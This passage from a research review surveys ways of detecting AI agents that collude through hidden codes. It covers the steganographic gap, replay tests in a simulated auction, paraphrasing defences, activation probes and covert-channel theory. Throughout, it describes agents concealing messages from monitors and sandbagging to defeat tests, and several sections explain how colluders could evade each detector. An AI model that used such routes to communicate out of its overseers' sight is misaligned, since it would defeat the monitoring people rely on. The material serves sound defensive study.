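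Δ / *I*(receiver) = 1 − *I*(outsider) / *I*(receiver),

which is 30/40, or 0.75. The outsider misses three quarters of the benefit that the receiver gets. A normalised gap of 1 means that the outsider gets no benefit at all.

The calculation uses each reader's improvement because one may be better at the task to begin with. In the table, each arrow goes from a reader's accuracy without the message to the same reader's accuracy with it.

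| Message and outsider | Receiver | Outsider | Gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded message, equally able outsider | 50% → 90% | 50% → 60% | 30 points | 0.75 |
| Plain message, equally able outsider | 50% → 90% | 50% → 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Plain message, outsider who knows less | 50% → 90% | 30% → 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Plain and easy message, weak outsider | 80% → 90% | 40% → 80% | −30 points | −3 |
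| Plain but difficult message, outsider who can't follow it | 50% → 90% | 50% → 60% | 30 points | 0.75 |

The first and last rows have the same numbers, although only one of the messages is coded. A positive gap means the receiver can use something the outsider can't, which may be a code or simply a better grasp of the subject.

The gap also depends on how useful the hidden information is for answering the overseer's question, whereas Simmons's warden cared how much information was hidden. Pages of hidden text produce no gap if they are irrelevant to the question. A single hidden yes or no can produce a large gap if it settles the question, even though it is hard to catch by reading the prisoner's letters.

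### Experiments with planted codes

Anwar and colleagues thought that existing models could hide very little on their own, so they planted codes and checked whether the gap changed as expected. They had a model write out its reasoning on a problem, then had the receiver and the outsider try to answer with and without that reasoning. Both had to answer immediately so that they couldn't solve the problem themselves.

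In one experiment the receiver and the outsider were copies of the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The problems were school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and puzzles about a series of coin flips. The receiver saw the reasoning in plain text, while the outsider saw it with some of the words enciphered by simple letter substitution. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were enciphered to 1 when all of them were. The zero was guaranteed, because identical models gain the same amount from identical text, but the smooth rise suggests that the gap can measure partial concealment.

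The next experiment used codes that the models had learned. The researchers trained one model to reason about coin flips using two code words, "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. They trained a second model with four code words, adding "East" for heads and "West" for tails, and a third with none.

| Receiver's code words | Outsider's code words | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 0.92 |
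| Two | None | 0.70 |
| Four | Two | 0.29 |
| None | None | 0.01 |

In both the second and third rows, the outsider lacks two of the receiver's code words, but the gaps are very different. An outsider that knows "Sun" and "Moon" can perhaps work out "East" and "West" from the sentences around them. An overseer therefore can't predict how well an outsider will do by counting the words it doesn't know.

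In a third experiment, the researchers trained the receiver, GPT-4.1, on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of enciphered reasoning. The reasoning described how to write a program with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that a secret input would trigger. The receiver and the outsider then had to use the reasoning to find the secret input, rather than the answer to a problem. The gap between them grew with the number of training examples, whichever outsider the researchers used.

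GPT-5 did worse as an outsider than the older GPT-4.1, so it left larger gaps. GPT-4.1 came from the same family as the receiver. Anwar and colleagues suggest that related models may share tendencies that help them read each other's ciphers, or that GPT-5 has stricter guardrails. If guardrails sometimes stopped GPT-5 from extracting the secret, the gap overstated how well the cipher hid it.

### Helping the outsider

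An outsider can also do better if it has more time to think. In another test with the coin puzzles, the researchers kept adding the word "Wait" to the outsider's reasoning to make it keep thinking about the coded text. The gap shrank as the outsider was allowed more words. The outsider also stated more often that "Sun" meant heads and "Moon" meant tails, so it was breaking the code. These codes were very simple, though, and extra thought wouldn't break a cipher with a properly random key.

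The researchers then used the gap to train a paraphraser. An ordinary paraphraser can close the gap by destroying the hidden information, but then the receiver does worse and the overseer never learns what the information was. The researchers rewarded theirs for a small gap and penalised it for changing the receiver's answer, so it scored best when it put the hidden information into words the outsider could understand. Its paraphrases nearly eliminated the gap while the receiver kept almost all of its benefit. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the answers helped the outsider much less.

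Such a paraphraser would be valuable to an overseer because it works like a translator. But an overseer who doesn't yet suspect that a code exists has none of the things needed to train it: an example of the code, a model that can read the code, and a task on which the code makes a difference.

### A signal that everyone can read

A message can carry information it shouldn't without producing a gap between the two readers. Anwar and colleagues trained a model, Qwen2.5-7B, to summarise loan applications and then decide each one from its summary alone. In the training data, the bank had rejected every English applicant and accepted every Welsh one. The researchers penalised the model for mentioning nationality, but trained it to write gloomy summaries for English applicants and cheerful ones for Welsh applicants. The model matched about 90% of the bank's decisions, compared with 70% for an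 honest rule based on income and expenses.

The outsider was the same model before this training. Given a summary, both models predicted 88% of the decisions correctly, because any capable reader can tell a gloomy summary from a cheerful one. There was therefore no positive gap, which is correct by definition, but the summaries could still harm English applicants.

The veiled bribe would give the same result. An honest officer understands the driver's remark as well as a corrupt one does, so comparing them would reveal no hidden code. The gap can reveal a message only if some readers don't understand it, so it can't reveal one that everybody understands and the speaker can deny.

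The researchers also asked both models to guess each applicant's nationality from the summary. The summaries didn't help either model, and the models were right only 44% and 46% of the time, even though nationality had determined the tone. An overseer would do better to test the sender for discrimination by changing the nationality on an application and checking whether the summary changes.

The same model might also behave differently later in training. Anwar and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Farquhar and colleagues on the same loan task. The model in that experiment also began by using tone, but after much more training it switched to a private code that did produce a gap. An overseer would therefore have to repeat the test throughout training.

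### Choosing the outsider

The normalised gap for the loan decisions was −1. The summary improved the receiver's accuracy by 11 points and the outsider's by about 22. Both ended up equally accurate, but the outsider had started lower because it hadn't trained on the loans. In the cipher experiment, replacing the outsider with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, also produced negative gaps when few words were enciphered. The smaller model was worse at the problems, so it had more to gain from reading somebody else's reasoning.

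The gap can be negative even when a message contains a code. Suppose the plain part of a message raises the receiver from 80% to 85%, and a coded part raises it further to 90%. A weak outsider that can read only the plain part goes from 40% to 60%. The receiver gains 10 points and the outsider gains 20, so the gap is −10 points, although half of the receiver's gain came from the code.

A weak outsider can also cause a false alarm if the message is too hard for it to follow. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing the receiver with several outsiders of different ability. If even very capable outsiders gain much less from the message than the receiver does, a code becomes a more likely explanation.

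Shared history matters as well as ability, as the Emergence towns show. An agent that had lived in the town would probably get more from a sentence about cold hands than an equally able newcomer would, so harmless slang would produce a positive gap. The overseer could let the newcomer read the town's old messages and repeat the test. If the gap closed, the agents had been relying on a shared history that anybody could look up, much as Carmen's friends relied on a film. If it stayed open, the overseer would have better reason to suspect a secret. Anwar and colleagues didn't run this test, but it follows from how they define the gap.

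### Choosing the task

An overseer who asks the wrong question can miss a code. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues enciphered the words in a model's reasoning but left the numbers unchanged. In some of the texts, they had also inserted sentences where the model remarked that somebody was testing it. When they asked the outsider for the answer to the original problem, the gap was close to zero, because the numbers were enough to solve it. When they asked whether the text contained one of the inserted remarks, the gap rose sharply as they enciphered more words.

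The researchers suggest that overseers use several tasks, each based on a specific danger. In one, the readers could judge whether the reasoning reveals a backdoor, and in another, whether it shows that the model knows it is being tested. These tasks would still miss dangers that nobody has thought of. The researchers hope that later versions won't need a chosen task. An overseer could, for example, give both readers the same message with many different prompts and look for consistent differences in their responses. Differences in style would then be a problem, since two models can phrase the same conclusion differently.

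Rare codes also take many questions to find. In the first example, where the gap was 30 points, an overseer would need about 37 questions for each of the four accuracies before the gap was twice its standard error. If only one message in ten is coded and the other nine help both readers equally, by 10 points, the average gap falls to 3 points, and the overseer would need about 4,300 questions for each accuracy. Using the same questions for both readers would probably reduce these numbers.

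### When the test is possible

Like any replay test, the comparison needs a message the overseer can present again, a response that does no real harm, and an effect that appears during the test. Anwar and colleagues say that written AI reasoning meets all three conditions. The overseer can give the reasoning to any model as often as he likes, and the model normally uses it immediately. The response is usually text or a request to use a tool, which the overseer can carry out in a sandbox, a closed copy of the model's working environment.

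However, a receiver that recognises the test could deliberately answer badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. It couldn't simply ignore its own reasoning, because that would look suspicious too. In the first example, it would have to match the outsider by answering correctly about 60% of the time, which requires knowing how well the outsider does. An overseer can make this harder by keeping the outsider's identity secret or by using several outsiders.

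Unintentional testing errors can also mislead the overseer. *U* is the best score a reader can reach, but the researchers estimate it by prompting the model and measuring its score. The overseer may see a code that doesn't exist if a poor prompt lowers the outsider's score, or miss a real one if it lowers the receiver's.

### Anthropic's paraphrasing test

Anwar and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only leading AI company to have publicly reported tests for encoded reasoning. They cite the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic released with its Claude Opus 4.6 model in February. Anthropic's test looks for codes that a model learned during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards it for good results.

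Anthropic collects the trained model's reasoning and has another model paraphrase it. It then trains one copy of the base model, the version from before reinforcement learning, on the original reasoning and another copy on the paraphrases. If the first copy performs better, the original wording may have contained something useful that the paraphrases lost.

This test can miss a code in two ways. If the code is a meaning code, the paraphrases still contain it, so both copies benefit. If the base model fails to learn the code from a limited number of examples, neither copy benefits. The test can also raise false alarms, because the paraphraser may leave out a legitimate reasoning step or produce text that is harder to learn from. Roger, who described the method in 2025, warned that these problems make both positive and negative results difficult to interpret.

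The table compares what the two tests should find if they work as intended.

| What the reasoning contains | Receiver compared with outsider | Original compared with paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Private wording code | Positive gap | Difference, if the base model learns the code |
| Private meaning code | Positive gap | No difference |
| Strange words that do nothing | No gap | No difference |
| Plain but very difficult argument | False alarm if the outsider is too weak | False alarm if the paraphrase loses a step |
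| Code that has nothing to do with the task | No gap | No difference |

Anwar and colleagues prefer their own method, largely because it can detect codes that survive paraphrasing. But Anthropic's test has an advantage they don't discuss. Both of its copies start from the same model, so neither can do better just because it was more capable to begin with. The steganographic gap requires an outsider that matches the receiver in everything except knowledge of the code, and every real outsider will differ in other ways.

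### Testing for the ability to reason in code

Either test could pass a model that can reason in code but didn't do so in the reasoning the overseer examined. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani, 4 December 2026) proposes looking for the ability itself. The proposal relies on transfer learning, in which training a model on one task changes how well it does on another.

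If an overseer could establish that a model was unable to reason in code, he would have good reason to trust its written reasoning without checking every passage. Learning that the model has this ability would tell him much less about any particular message, because the model may never use it. He would still have to find out whether a receiver was using a code.

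## AI sellers with a private code in a simulated market

Denamganaï's October 2026 test compares what two readers do after reading a message, whereas the steganographic gap compares what they can get out of it. Rewording a message without changing its meaning should not change how an ordinary reader acts. It may change how a partner following a wording code acts, because the rewording can destroy the code. The test therefore shows both versions to the partner and to an outsider placed in the partner's role, and measures how much each one's actions change.

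The experiment used a *continuous double auction*, a market where sellers post asking prices, buyers post bids, and a trade happens when the two meet. Three sellers valued each lot at 80 and three buyers valued it at 100, so both sides could gain from any price in between. Copies of one language model, DeepSeek v4-flash, played all six traders for ten simulated hours. Each seller could send one message an hour, which the other sellers read at the start of the next hour.

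Denamganaï ran ten markets of each of five kinds:

- **No collusion.** The sellers had no private arrangement.
- **Shared bonus.** Two sellers had private instructions saying that their companies had an agreement and that their bonuses depended on their combined profit. The sender's messages were neutral remarks about the market.
- **Stated intention.** The pair shared a bonus, and the sender also announced its next move in plain words, such as "Sticking with my ask this hour".
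- **Code.** The pair shared a bonus and a code. The first letter of the sender's neutral remark told its partner whether to hold its price or lower it.
- **Code and stated intention.** The sender used the code and also announced a move, which agreed with the code in some hours and contradicted it in others.

A script generated the sender's messages. For the neutral remarks, it had eight sentences, each in two versions with the same meaning but different first letters, and it picked the first letter at random. The sender's messages were therefore statistically identical in the code markets and the shared-bonus markets, so a monitor reading only those messages could do no better than chance at telling the two kinds of market apart.

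### Measuring a reaction to wording

The test works on the logs after a market has closed:

1. Choose an hour in which the partner had just received a message from the sender. Denamganaï sampled 40 of the 90 such hours in each kind of market.
2. Have another model reword the message and keep its meaning.
3. Give the partner's logged prompt to a fresh copy of its model, five times with the original message and five times with the reworded one.
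4. Do the same with the outsider. This is another copy of the same model, and it gets the same prompt without the partner's private instructions, memory and notes.
5. Sort the replies by whether the seller lowers, holds, raises or withdraws its asking price.
6. Work out how much each reader's mix of actions changed, and subtract the outsider's change from the partner's.

Leaving out the notes is essential. In all 40 sampled hours of the first code markets, the partner's notes mentioned the code.

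The test measures change by total variation distance, which also limited what the prison warden could learn. If *p*(*a*) is the chance of action *a* after the original message and *q*(*a*) the chance after the reworded one, the change is

½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|.

Suppose the partner holds its price 90% of the time after the original message and lowers it 10% of the time. After the rewording, it holds its price 30% of the time and lowers it 70%. The partner's change is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. The outsider holds its price 50% of the time after the original and 45% after the rewording, and lowers it the rest of the time, so the outsider's change is 0.05. Denamganaï calls the difference between the two changes, here 0.55, Partner-Outsider Positive Listening (PoPLi).

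With only five replies to each version, some change will appear by chance. Even if both sets of replies were to the same message, a seller that holds its price half the time and otherwise lowers it would seem to change by about 0.25 on average, and one that holds 90% of the time by about 0.13. An erratic seller could therefore look as if it were following a code. To correct for this, Denamganaï collected five more replies to the unchanged message, measured how much the two sets of replies to that message differed, and subtracted that difference from each reader's change.

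### What the test and the monitors found

The difference was between 0.48 and 0.59 when the sellers had a code and close to zero when they didn't. The last two columns of the table show how many of the ten markets a monitor flagged as collusive. The monitor was another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Kind of market | Partner-outsider difference (95% interval) | Flagged from the sender's messages | Flagged from every seller's messages |
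|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 | 9 |
| Shared bonus | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 | 10 |
| Stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 | 10 |
| Code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 | 6 |
| Code, stated intention agrees | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 | 9 |
| Code, stated intention contradicts | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 0 | 9 (same ten markets) |

The monitor couldn't tell the kinds of market apart with either set of messages. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged fewer markets with the code alone than markets with no collusion, and it never named the two colluding sellers. A stronger model might have given less weight to honest sellers' talk of price floors, but the scripted remarks would still have contained nothing for it to detect.

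The difference came entirely from changes in the partner's actions. In a first run of the code markets, the rewording changed the partner's actions by 0.615 and the outsider's by 0.000. That outsider didn't know the partner's previous asking price, so Denamganaï repeated the test with an outsider that knew it, which gave the 0.59 in the table.

A difference of zero would mean little if the outsider ignored every message. Denamganaï therefore also replaced the sender's message with others it might have sent, which changed the meaning as well as the wording. In the stated-intention markets, this changed the outsider's actions by 0.05, with an interval of 0.003 to 0.104, so the outsider did respond to the messages, but only slightly. It may have understood them but distrusted the sender as a competitor.

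The replays were fairly faithful. The partner's most common reply to the unchanged prompt matched what it had done in the market in 84% of the earlier checks and 92% of the later ones. The rewording changed the first letter in 236 of 240 messages, and a model judged that 231 kept their meaning. The figure for meaning is weaker evidence, because the same model had done the rewording and had recognised only 13 of 16 pairs known to mean the same.

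The test also detected the code when the partner didn't always obey it. The partner obeyed in 74% of hours when the sender's plain words agreed with the code and in 57% when they contradicted it, and the test detected the code in both cases.

### What the test misses

Paraphrasing cannot detect a code carried by a message's meaning. Suppose the two sellers had agreed that any remark about shipping meant "lower your price". The reworded message would still be about shipping, so the partner would still lower its price, and the measured change in its response would be zero. Denamganaï proves that the change is zero whatever the pair does, provided that both readers respond only to meaning and the paraphraser is ideal. An overseer could instead replace the message with a remark on another subject, but the partner might have honest reasons to care more than an outsider does about what the sender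 says.

The test also found nothing in the shared-bonus markets, and it couldn't have, because two sellers who both profit from high prices can keep them high without communicating. An overseer would have to look for this kind of coordination in the prices, as the airline study looked for it in the number of seats.

Denamganaï assumes that the colluders don't know about the test. A partner that recognised a replay could defeat the test by answering as an honest seller would, and agents that authenticate their messages could also defeat it. The test rewords only the latest message, so it would miss a convention that earlier messages carry.

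If two agents share a convention because they are copies of the same model, an outsider made from that model may understand it too, and the difference between partner and outsider will shrink. Denamganaï suggests adding two outsiders, one given a summary of the pair's past exchanges and one that runs on another company's model. If the difference is larger with the other company's model, the convention depended on the shared weights.

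Harmless shorthand could cause a false alarm here too, if a paraphraser replaced an unfamiliar nickname with a vaguer term and only the partner reacted to the lost detail. Denamganaï leaves this case to later work.

The experiment also tested the easiest kind of code, one that the experimenter planted and that rewording almost always destroys. It didn't test private readings like those some agents in *Despite Instructions* came to share through repeated interaction alone.

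### Rewording every message

In the test, only copies of the agents see the reworded messages. An overseer could instead reword every message before delivery, as the wartime censors did with telegrams. In this market, that would have stopped the sellers' code from working.

Paraphrasing greatly reduces how much information a wording code can carry. Denamganaï cites 2023 work by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, who found that paraphrasing limited the codes they had built to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. A kilobyte is roughly 170 English words, so an agent would need about 57 words to send one yes or no, and many ordinary messages are longer than that. Mathew and colleagues found that one-bit codes adapted to a paraphraser still got through more than 90% of the time.

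Codes can also operate at a level between single words and overall meaning. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, studied codes that depend on the pattern of steps in a model's written reasoning, such as the kind of thinking it does at each point. A strong paraphraser changes the words but usually leaves those steps in place. Across four model families and two kinds of problem, these codes survived paraphrasing better than keyword-based codes, without making the reasoning less useful. A paraphraser designed with this strategy in mind removed much of the hidden information, but an overseer has to suspect this kind of code before building such a paraphraser.

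More drastic rewording disrupts more kinds of code but also does more damage to the text. Anwar and colleagues tested two paraphrasers on 1,000 loan summaries for each of several kinds of code, and measured how well a decoder could still recover the hidden messages. Codes based on meaning survived both paraphrasers. The more aggressive one disrupted codes based on sentence structure and layout, but it also made the summaries vague and dropped details such as high expenses and negative cash flow. Those details were the reasons for rejecting applicants, so decisions based on the reworded summaries leaned towards acceptance. A bank that used this defence would therefore make worse loans, even if its summaries contained no code.

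### Probes of the agents' activations

An overseer with access to the agents' activations may not need their messages. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of agents in simulated committees. Four agents discussed two options and then voted. In half of the 100 runs, two agents were told to push the worse option and given a private channel in which to plan.

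The probe learned which pattern of activations best separated colluding agents from honest ones, and scored each agent by how closely it fitted that pattern. The researchers combined the scores in several ways. If the four agents score 2.2, 1.8, 0.3 and −0.3, one method takes the highest score, 2.2. Another subtracts the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two, which gives 2.0. The second method suits a pair of colluders but assumes the overseer knows there are two. Other methods use the activations directly, for example by measuring how similar they are across agents.

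The hardest test for a text monitor was a blackjack game. One player counted cards and told a teammate when to bet more, using table talk in a code they had invented beforehand. The test included 20 such games and 20 honest ones. The best method for each of four models had an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00, although the probes had trained only on committees. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* quotes Carissa Cullen as saying that Claude Sonnet 5, when asked to look for suspicious behaviour, marked every game as collusion.

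The probes did less well on six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, where the best method caught 38% of collusive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That false-alarm rate is uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 8%. No single way of combining the scores was best throughout, so an overseer wouldn't know in advance which to use.

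Rose and colleagues also tried the probes on agents that nobody had told to collude. Two agents had to check each other's work, but a software bug stopped them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusion, such as approving the work anyway. The five methods had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.73, and three were no better than chance. The agents openly stated what they were doing in only two of the 229 rounds. The researchers say some of these agents may simply have shown poor judgement.

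### Detecting an instruction or a decision

In Rose and colleagues' committees, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, separated receiving the instruction from following it by adding agents that received the same instruction and a note saying they had decided to refuse.

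| Probe and comparison | AUC |
|---|---|
| Published method, colluders against refusers | 0.46 |
| Probe trained with refusers as innocent examples | 1.00 |
| The same probe after removing the instruction and private messages | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices, after the same removal | 0.73 |

The published method couldn't tell colluders from refusers. Training with refusers produced a perfect score, but the score depended mostly on the instruction and the note in the prompt. When Mohsin and Rahman removed these and measured the activations again on the same public messages, most of the difference between colluders and refusers disappeared. Removing them also gave the probe unfamiliar inputs, which may explain some of the drop. But the probe flagged 59% of the runs in which agents had the instruction and never acted on it, compared with 90% of the runs in which they acted on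 it. This supports Denamganaï's objection that a probe can flag agents that aren't colluding.

The same doubt applies to the blackjack result, because only the colluding players had been told to signal. Mohsin and Rahman didn't test blackjack.

The study found another problem with how researchers score detectors. A detector that sees the committee's votes can succeed by checking whether anyone voted for the option the colluders wanted. That check alone had an AUC of 0.990, but it could not be used before the vote, when an overseer could still have intervened. Text monitors also had little evidence at that stage, because in 57% of attempts no colluder had argued for the option in public.

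Mohsin and Rahman tested whether activations reveal a decision at all by giving agents the instruction and leaving them free to refuse. All the agents had the same prompt, so a probe couldn't rely on it to separate those who joined from those who refused. The best probe caught 45% of collusion attempts before the vote at a 1% false-alarm rate. If one committee in 1,000 were colluding, only about 4% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

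They also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights and used prompts that didn't mention collusion. The probe that had relied on the instruction still scored these agents higher than honest ones, with an AUC of 0.995. But at its original threshold, it raised alarms in 21% to 28% of the honest runs. The probe for decisions raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the runs with the trained-in goal. An overseer would have to reset the threshold using honest runs from the new setup.

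A probe that detects instructions is still useful when the overseer can't see them, for example after an attacker has inserted one into an agent's input. It could also detect a meaning code that the partner-outsider test would miss, as long as holding the goal leaves a trace in the activations. But colluders may be able to hide from it. When the researchers told agents that a monitor was reading their activations and told the colluders to evade it, the share of attempts the probe caught fell from 87% to 55%. The colluders had only been asked to evade the probe, not trained to do so.

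### Statistics over many agents

The operator of a marketplace where different companies' agents trade can't inspect the agents' activations and may not be able to replay their prompts. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for this situation that would use only what the operator can see: the agents' messages, the timing of their actions, and the tools they use.

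Suppose agents for four suppliers bid for a series of contracts, and some of them have secretly arranged who will win each one. Every bid may look reasonable. The detector would estimate the *mutual information* between the agents' messages and the winner, which is how much the messages reduce a reader's uncertainty about who wins. With four equally likely winners, the uncertainty is 2 bits, so messages that narrow the possibilities to two equally likely winners provide 1 bit. The detector would then shuffle the agents' names and check whether the link between agents and outcomes was stronger in the real records than in the shuffled ones. It would combine these results with signs of unusual wording, timing and tool use.

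Honest messages can predict outcomes too, because a supplier that mentions spare capacity may bid low and win. Ghanem would therefore set the alarm threshold using runs without collusion, so that at most 1% or 0.1% of them triggered it. Ghanem also plans to test the detector against colluders that keep changing their code to avoid it. The paper's performance figures are placeholders for results Ghanem hasn't measured yet, so there is no evidence that the detector works.

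The paper does extend the limit on the prison warden's detection to an overseer who sees only a share ρ of the colluders' messages. If ε is the relative entropy between honest and collusive behaviour and α the false-alarm rate, then

share of collusion caught ≤ α + √(ρε/2).

With ε = 0.005 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, an overseer who sees every message can catch at most 6% of collusion. One who sees a quarter of the messages (ρ = 0.25) can catch at most 3.5%. The second figure assumes that each message adds evidence independently.

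In mid-2026, thousands of agents that described themselves as OpenAI models doing web research began using a small German wiki as a message board. They shared answers to timed questions while a volunteer moderator deleted their posts by hand. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) analysed 13,692 of the wiki's edits to test whether coordination was statistically detectable.

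The main test took pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours and counted how many came from two different agents. It then shuffled the agents' names among the edits 2,000 times to see what count to expect by chance. A programming mistake made the first attempt appear to show strong coordination, with a *p*-value of about 0.0005, the lowest that 2,000 shuffles can give. The program had already thrown out every pair in which both edits came from the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs were between different agents, and the result would have been significant whatever the agents had done. Murtuza noticed the mistake because the count of pairs between different agents equalled the total.

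The corrected test suggested the opposite. Different agents made 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (89%), significantly fewer than in the shuffled data. Agents tended to make several edits in a row to a page they were already working on, and this outweighed any sign of coordination in the total. An overseer who relied on that statistic might have concluded that the agents were working alone.

Murtuza found the language of relaying in 4,320 edits, almost a third of the total. A first search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had flagged only 33. A sample of the posts showed that the agents used words like "relay", "cohort" and "confirmed", and a search for those words found the rest.

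## Limiting how much a message can carry: the confinement problem

An overseer who can't find a code can still try to limit how much information a message can carry, so that a code won't fit. Computer scientists took up this approach in the 1970s, when several people often shared one machine and ran programs they hadn't written.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program, such as one that calculates taxes. The customer can stop the program from sending messages or leaving files for its owner, but the owner has to get a copy of the bill. The program could leak information about the data through the exact amount billed. Here the program is the sender, its owner is the intended receiver, and the customer is the overseer. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the *confinement problem*.

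If the bill can be any amount from $100.00 to $110.23, it has 1,024 possible values and can carry 10 bits. If it must be a whole number of dollars from $100 to $110, it has 11 possible values and can carry about 3.5 bits. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would require further measures.

He removed the channel by *masking*, which means the customer decides what goes into it. She works out the bill from published prices, and the service can refuse the job if it disagrees, as with purchase orders. The owner would have to make that decision without consulting the program, because otherwise a refusal could carry one bit of information.

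Other channels are harder to remove. A program can slow down a shared computer in a pattern that another program detects. Lampson called this a "covert" channel because nobody designed it to carry information, and called the bill a "legitimate" channel. The operating system could disguise the pattern by delaying the program or adding pointless disk activity, but this might make the system much less efficient. For customers who could accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting the channel's capacity instead.

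### One bit about a loan

In June 2026, Schroeder de Witt argued that narrowing a channel limits how much information leaks but may not limit the harm. Suppose the customer's record contains 1,000 bits and the program can send only one of two bills, $100 or $101, so it can leak one bit. Publishing the whole record would cost the customer $12,000. Of this, $10,000 comes from losing a loan because lenders learn that she will default, and the other $2,000 is spread evenly over the rest of the record.

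| What leaks | Amount of information | Harm to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary bit, such as whether her phone number is odd | 1 bit | About $2 |
| Whether she will default | At most 1 bit | $10,000 |
| The whole record | 1,000 bits | $12,000 |

A customer who assumed that harm was proportional to leakage would expect a one-bit leak to cost her $12. An arbitrary bit would cost her less, but the bit about her loan costs over 800 times that estimate. The program can work out from her income, debts and missed payments that she will default, even if the record doesn't say so.

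A program that leaked bits at random would be unlikely to reveal anything so damaging. Schroeder de Witt focuses on *strategic* agents, which reason about what to send and how the receiver will interpret it. He calls the difficulty of containing them the strategic confinement problem.

The program and its owner may not have to agree in advance on what the bill means. People trying to name the same number from 1 to 100 without talking often choose 1, 50 or 100, because those numbers stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices *focal points*. Similarly, two agents that know how lending works might both single out default as the fact worth sending. The program then only has to use the bill to signal yes or no. If eight facts seemed equally important, it would need another three bits to identify which one it meant. The agents would also have to make the same guess about which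 bill meant "yes".

Moskowitz and Kang (1994) made part of this argument in *Covert Channels*, warning that capacity is a poor measure of danger when a secret is short and very sensitive. They described a channel that takes one unit of time to send the first bit, two to send the second, four to send the third, and so on. Its capacity is zero, because capacity is a long-run average rate and each bit takes twice as long as the one before. Yet it can send four bits without error in 15 units of time. They proposed that designers also decide how long a message they would tolerate, and how quickly and accurately it could be sent. Schroeder de Witt adds an explanation of how two agents could settle on the most damaging message without planning it together.

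### Three conditions that would limit the harm

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage tells the customer something about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to single out a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could choose.

He thinks designers could take the first condition for granted with ordinary programs, which don't favor a credit score over any other part of the record. But a program's author may have a reason to write one that does. The owner in Lampson's example could have written the program specifically to reveal who will default, so a customer who doesn't trust the owner shouldn't rely on this condition. With AI agents, nobody has to plan the leak, and the agent can choose a different fact for each customer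 after reading the record.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about shared knowledge, from tests of more than 20 models on games in which players try to make the same choice without communicating. The models often did as well as people or better, but they did badly when the obvious choice depended on numerical common sense or subtle cultural cues. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups, which suggests that a customer might be safer if the program and its owner used models from different companies. However, mixed groups matched or beat people when each model was prompted to pick the option most culturally relevant to humans. None of the games involved choosing which secret to leak, and that may be harder than choosing from a short list of answers.

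The condition about capacity is too weak as stated. Suppose 20% of customers default, so whether a customer defaults has an entropy of about 0.72 bits. An intermediary swaps the two possible bills at random 11% of the time, which reduces the channel's capacity to 0.5 bits. The condition now holds, but the bill that stands for "default" still raises the owner's estimate of the chance of default from 20% to 67%, and the other bill lowers it to 3%. The owner still can't be certain, but a lender can refuse a loan without being certain. Elsewhere in the paper, Schroeder de Witt gives a stricter test, under which the channel would have to carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

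Rare facts need even less capacity. If one customer in 1,000 has a particular illness, identifying that customer takes about 10 bits, or a hundredth of a bit per customer. A limit averaging a tenth of a bit per customer would allow ten times that, even though it sounds strict.

### When harm is spread over many bits

Limits on leakage work much better when a secret is hard to guess. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) proved in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* that a leak of *n* bits can multiply the chance of guessing any fact about the data by at most 2ⁿ. A one-bit leak can therefore at most double it. If a customer is equally likely to default or not, the chance of guessing which can rise from 50% to 100%. But the chance of guessing a random six-digit PIN can rise only from one in a million to one in 500,000.

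This bound holds however cleverly the sender chooses what to leak, and even if the receiver decides what to guess after seeing the message. It gives the customer a guarantee against strategic agents, provided the harm comes only from guessing something long. But she has to count every message, because one bit a month could reveal the whole PIN in 20 months.

She also has to measure the leak correctly. Issa and colleagues use *maximal leakage*, which is based on the greatest possible improvement in guessing and can be larger than capacity. When an intermediary swaps 11% of the bills, the chance of a correct guess can rise by a factor of at most 2 × (1 − 0.11), or 1.78. Calculating that limit from the capacity of 0.5 bits would give only 2^0.5, or 1.41.

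US government guidance from the 1990s shows how much the acceptable limit depends on the secret. The official criteria recommended eliminating channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where possible, and slowing the rest to 1 bit per second or less. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, objected that no single limit suited every system and compared two examples:

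| Secret | Speed of the channel | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 satellite images of crops | 10,000 bits per second | 18 images in an hour, less than 0.2% of the total |
| A 64-bit encryption key, used for eight hours | 0.1 bits per second | The whole key in under 11 minutes |

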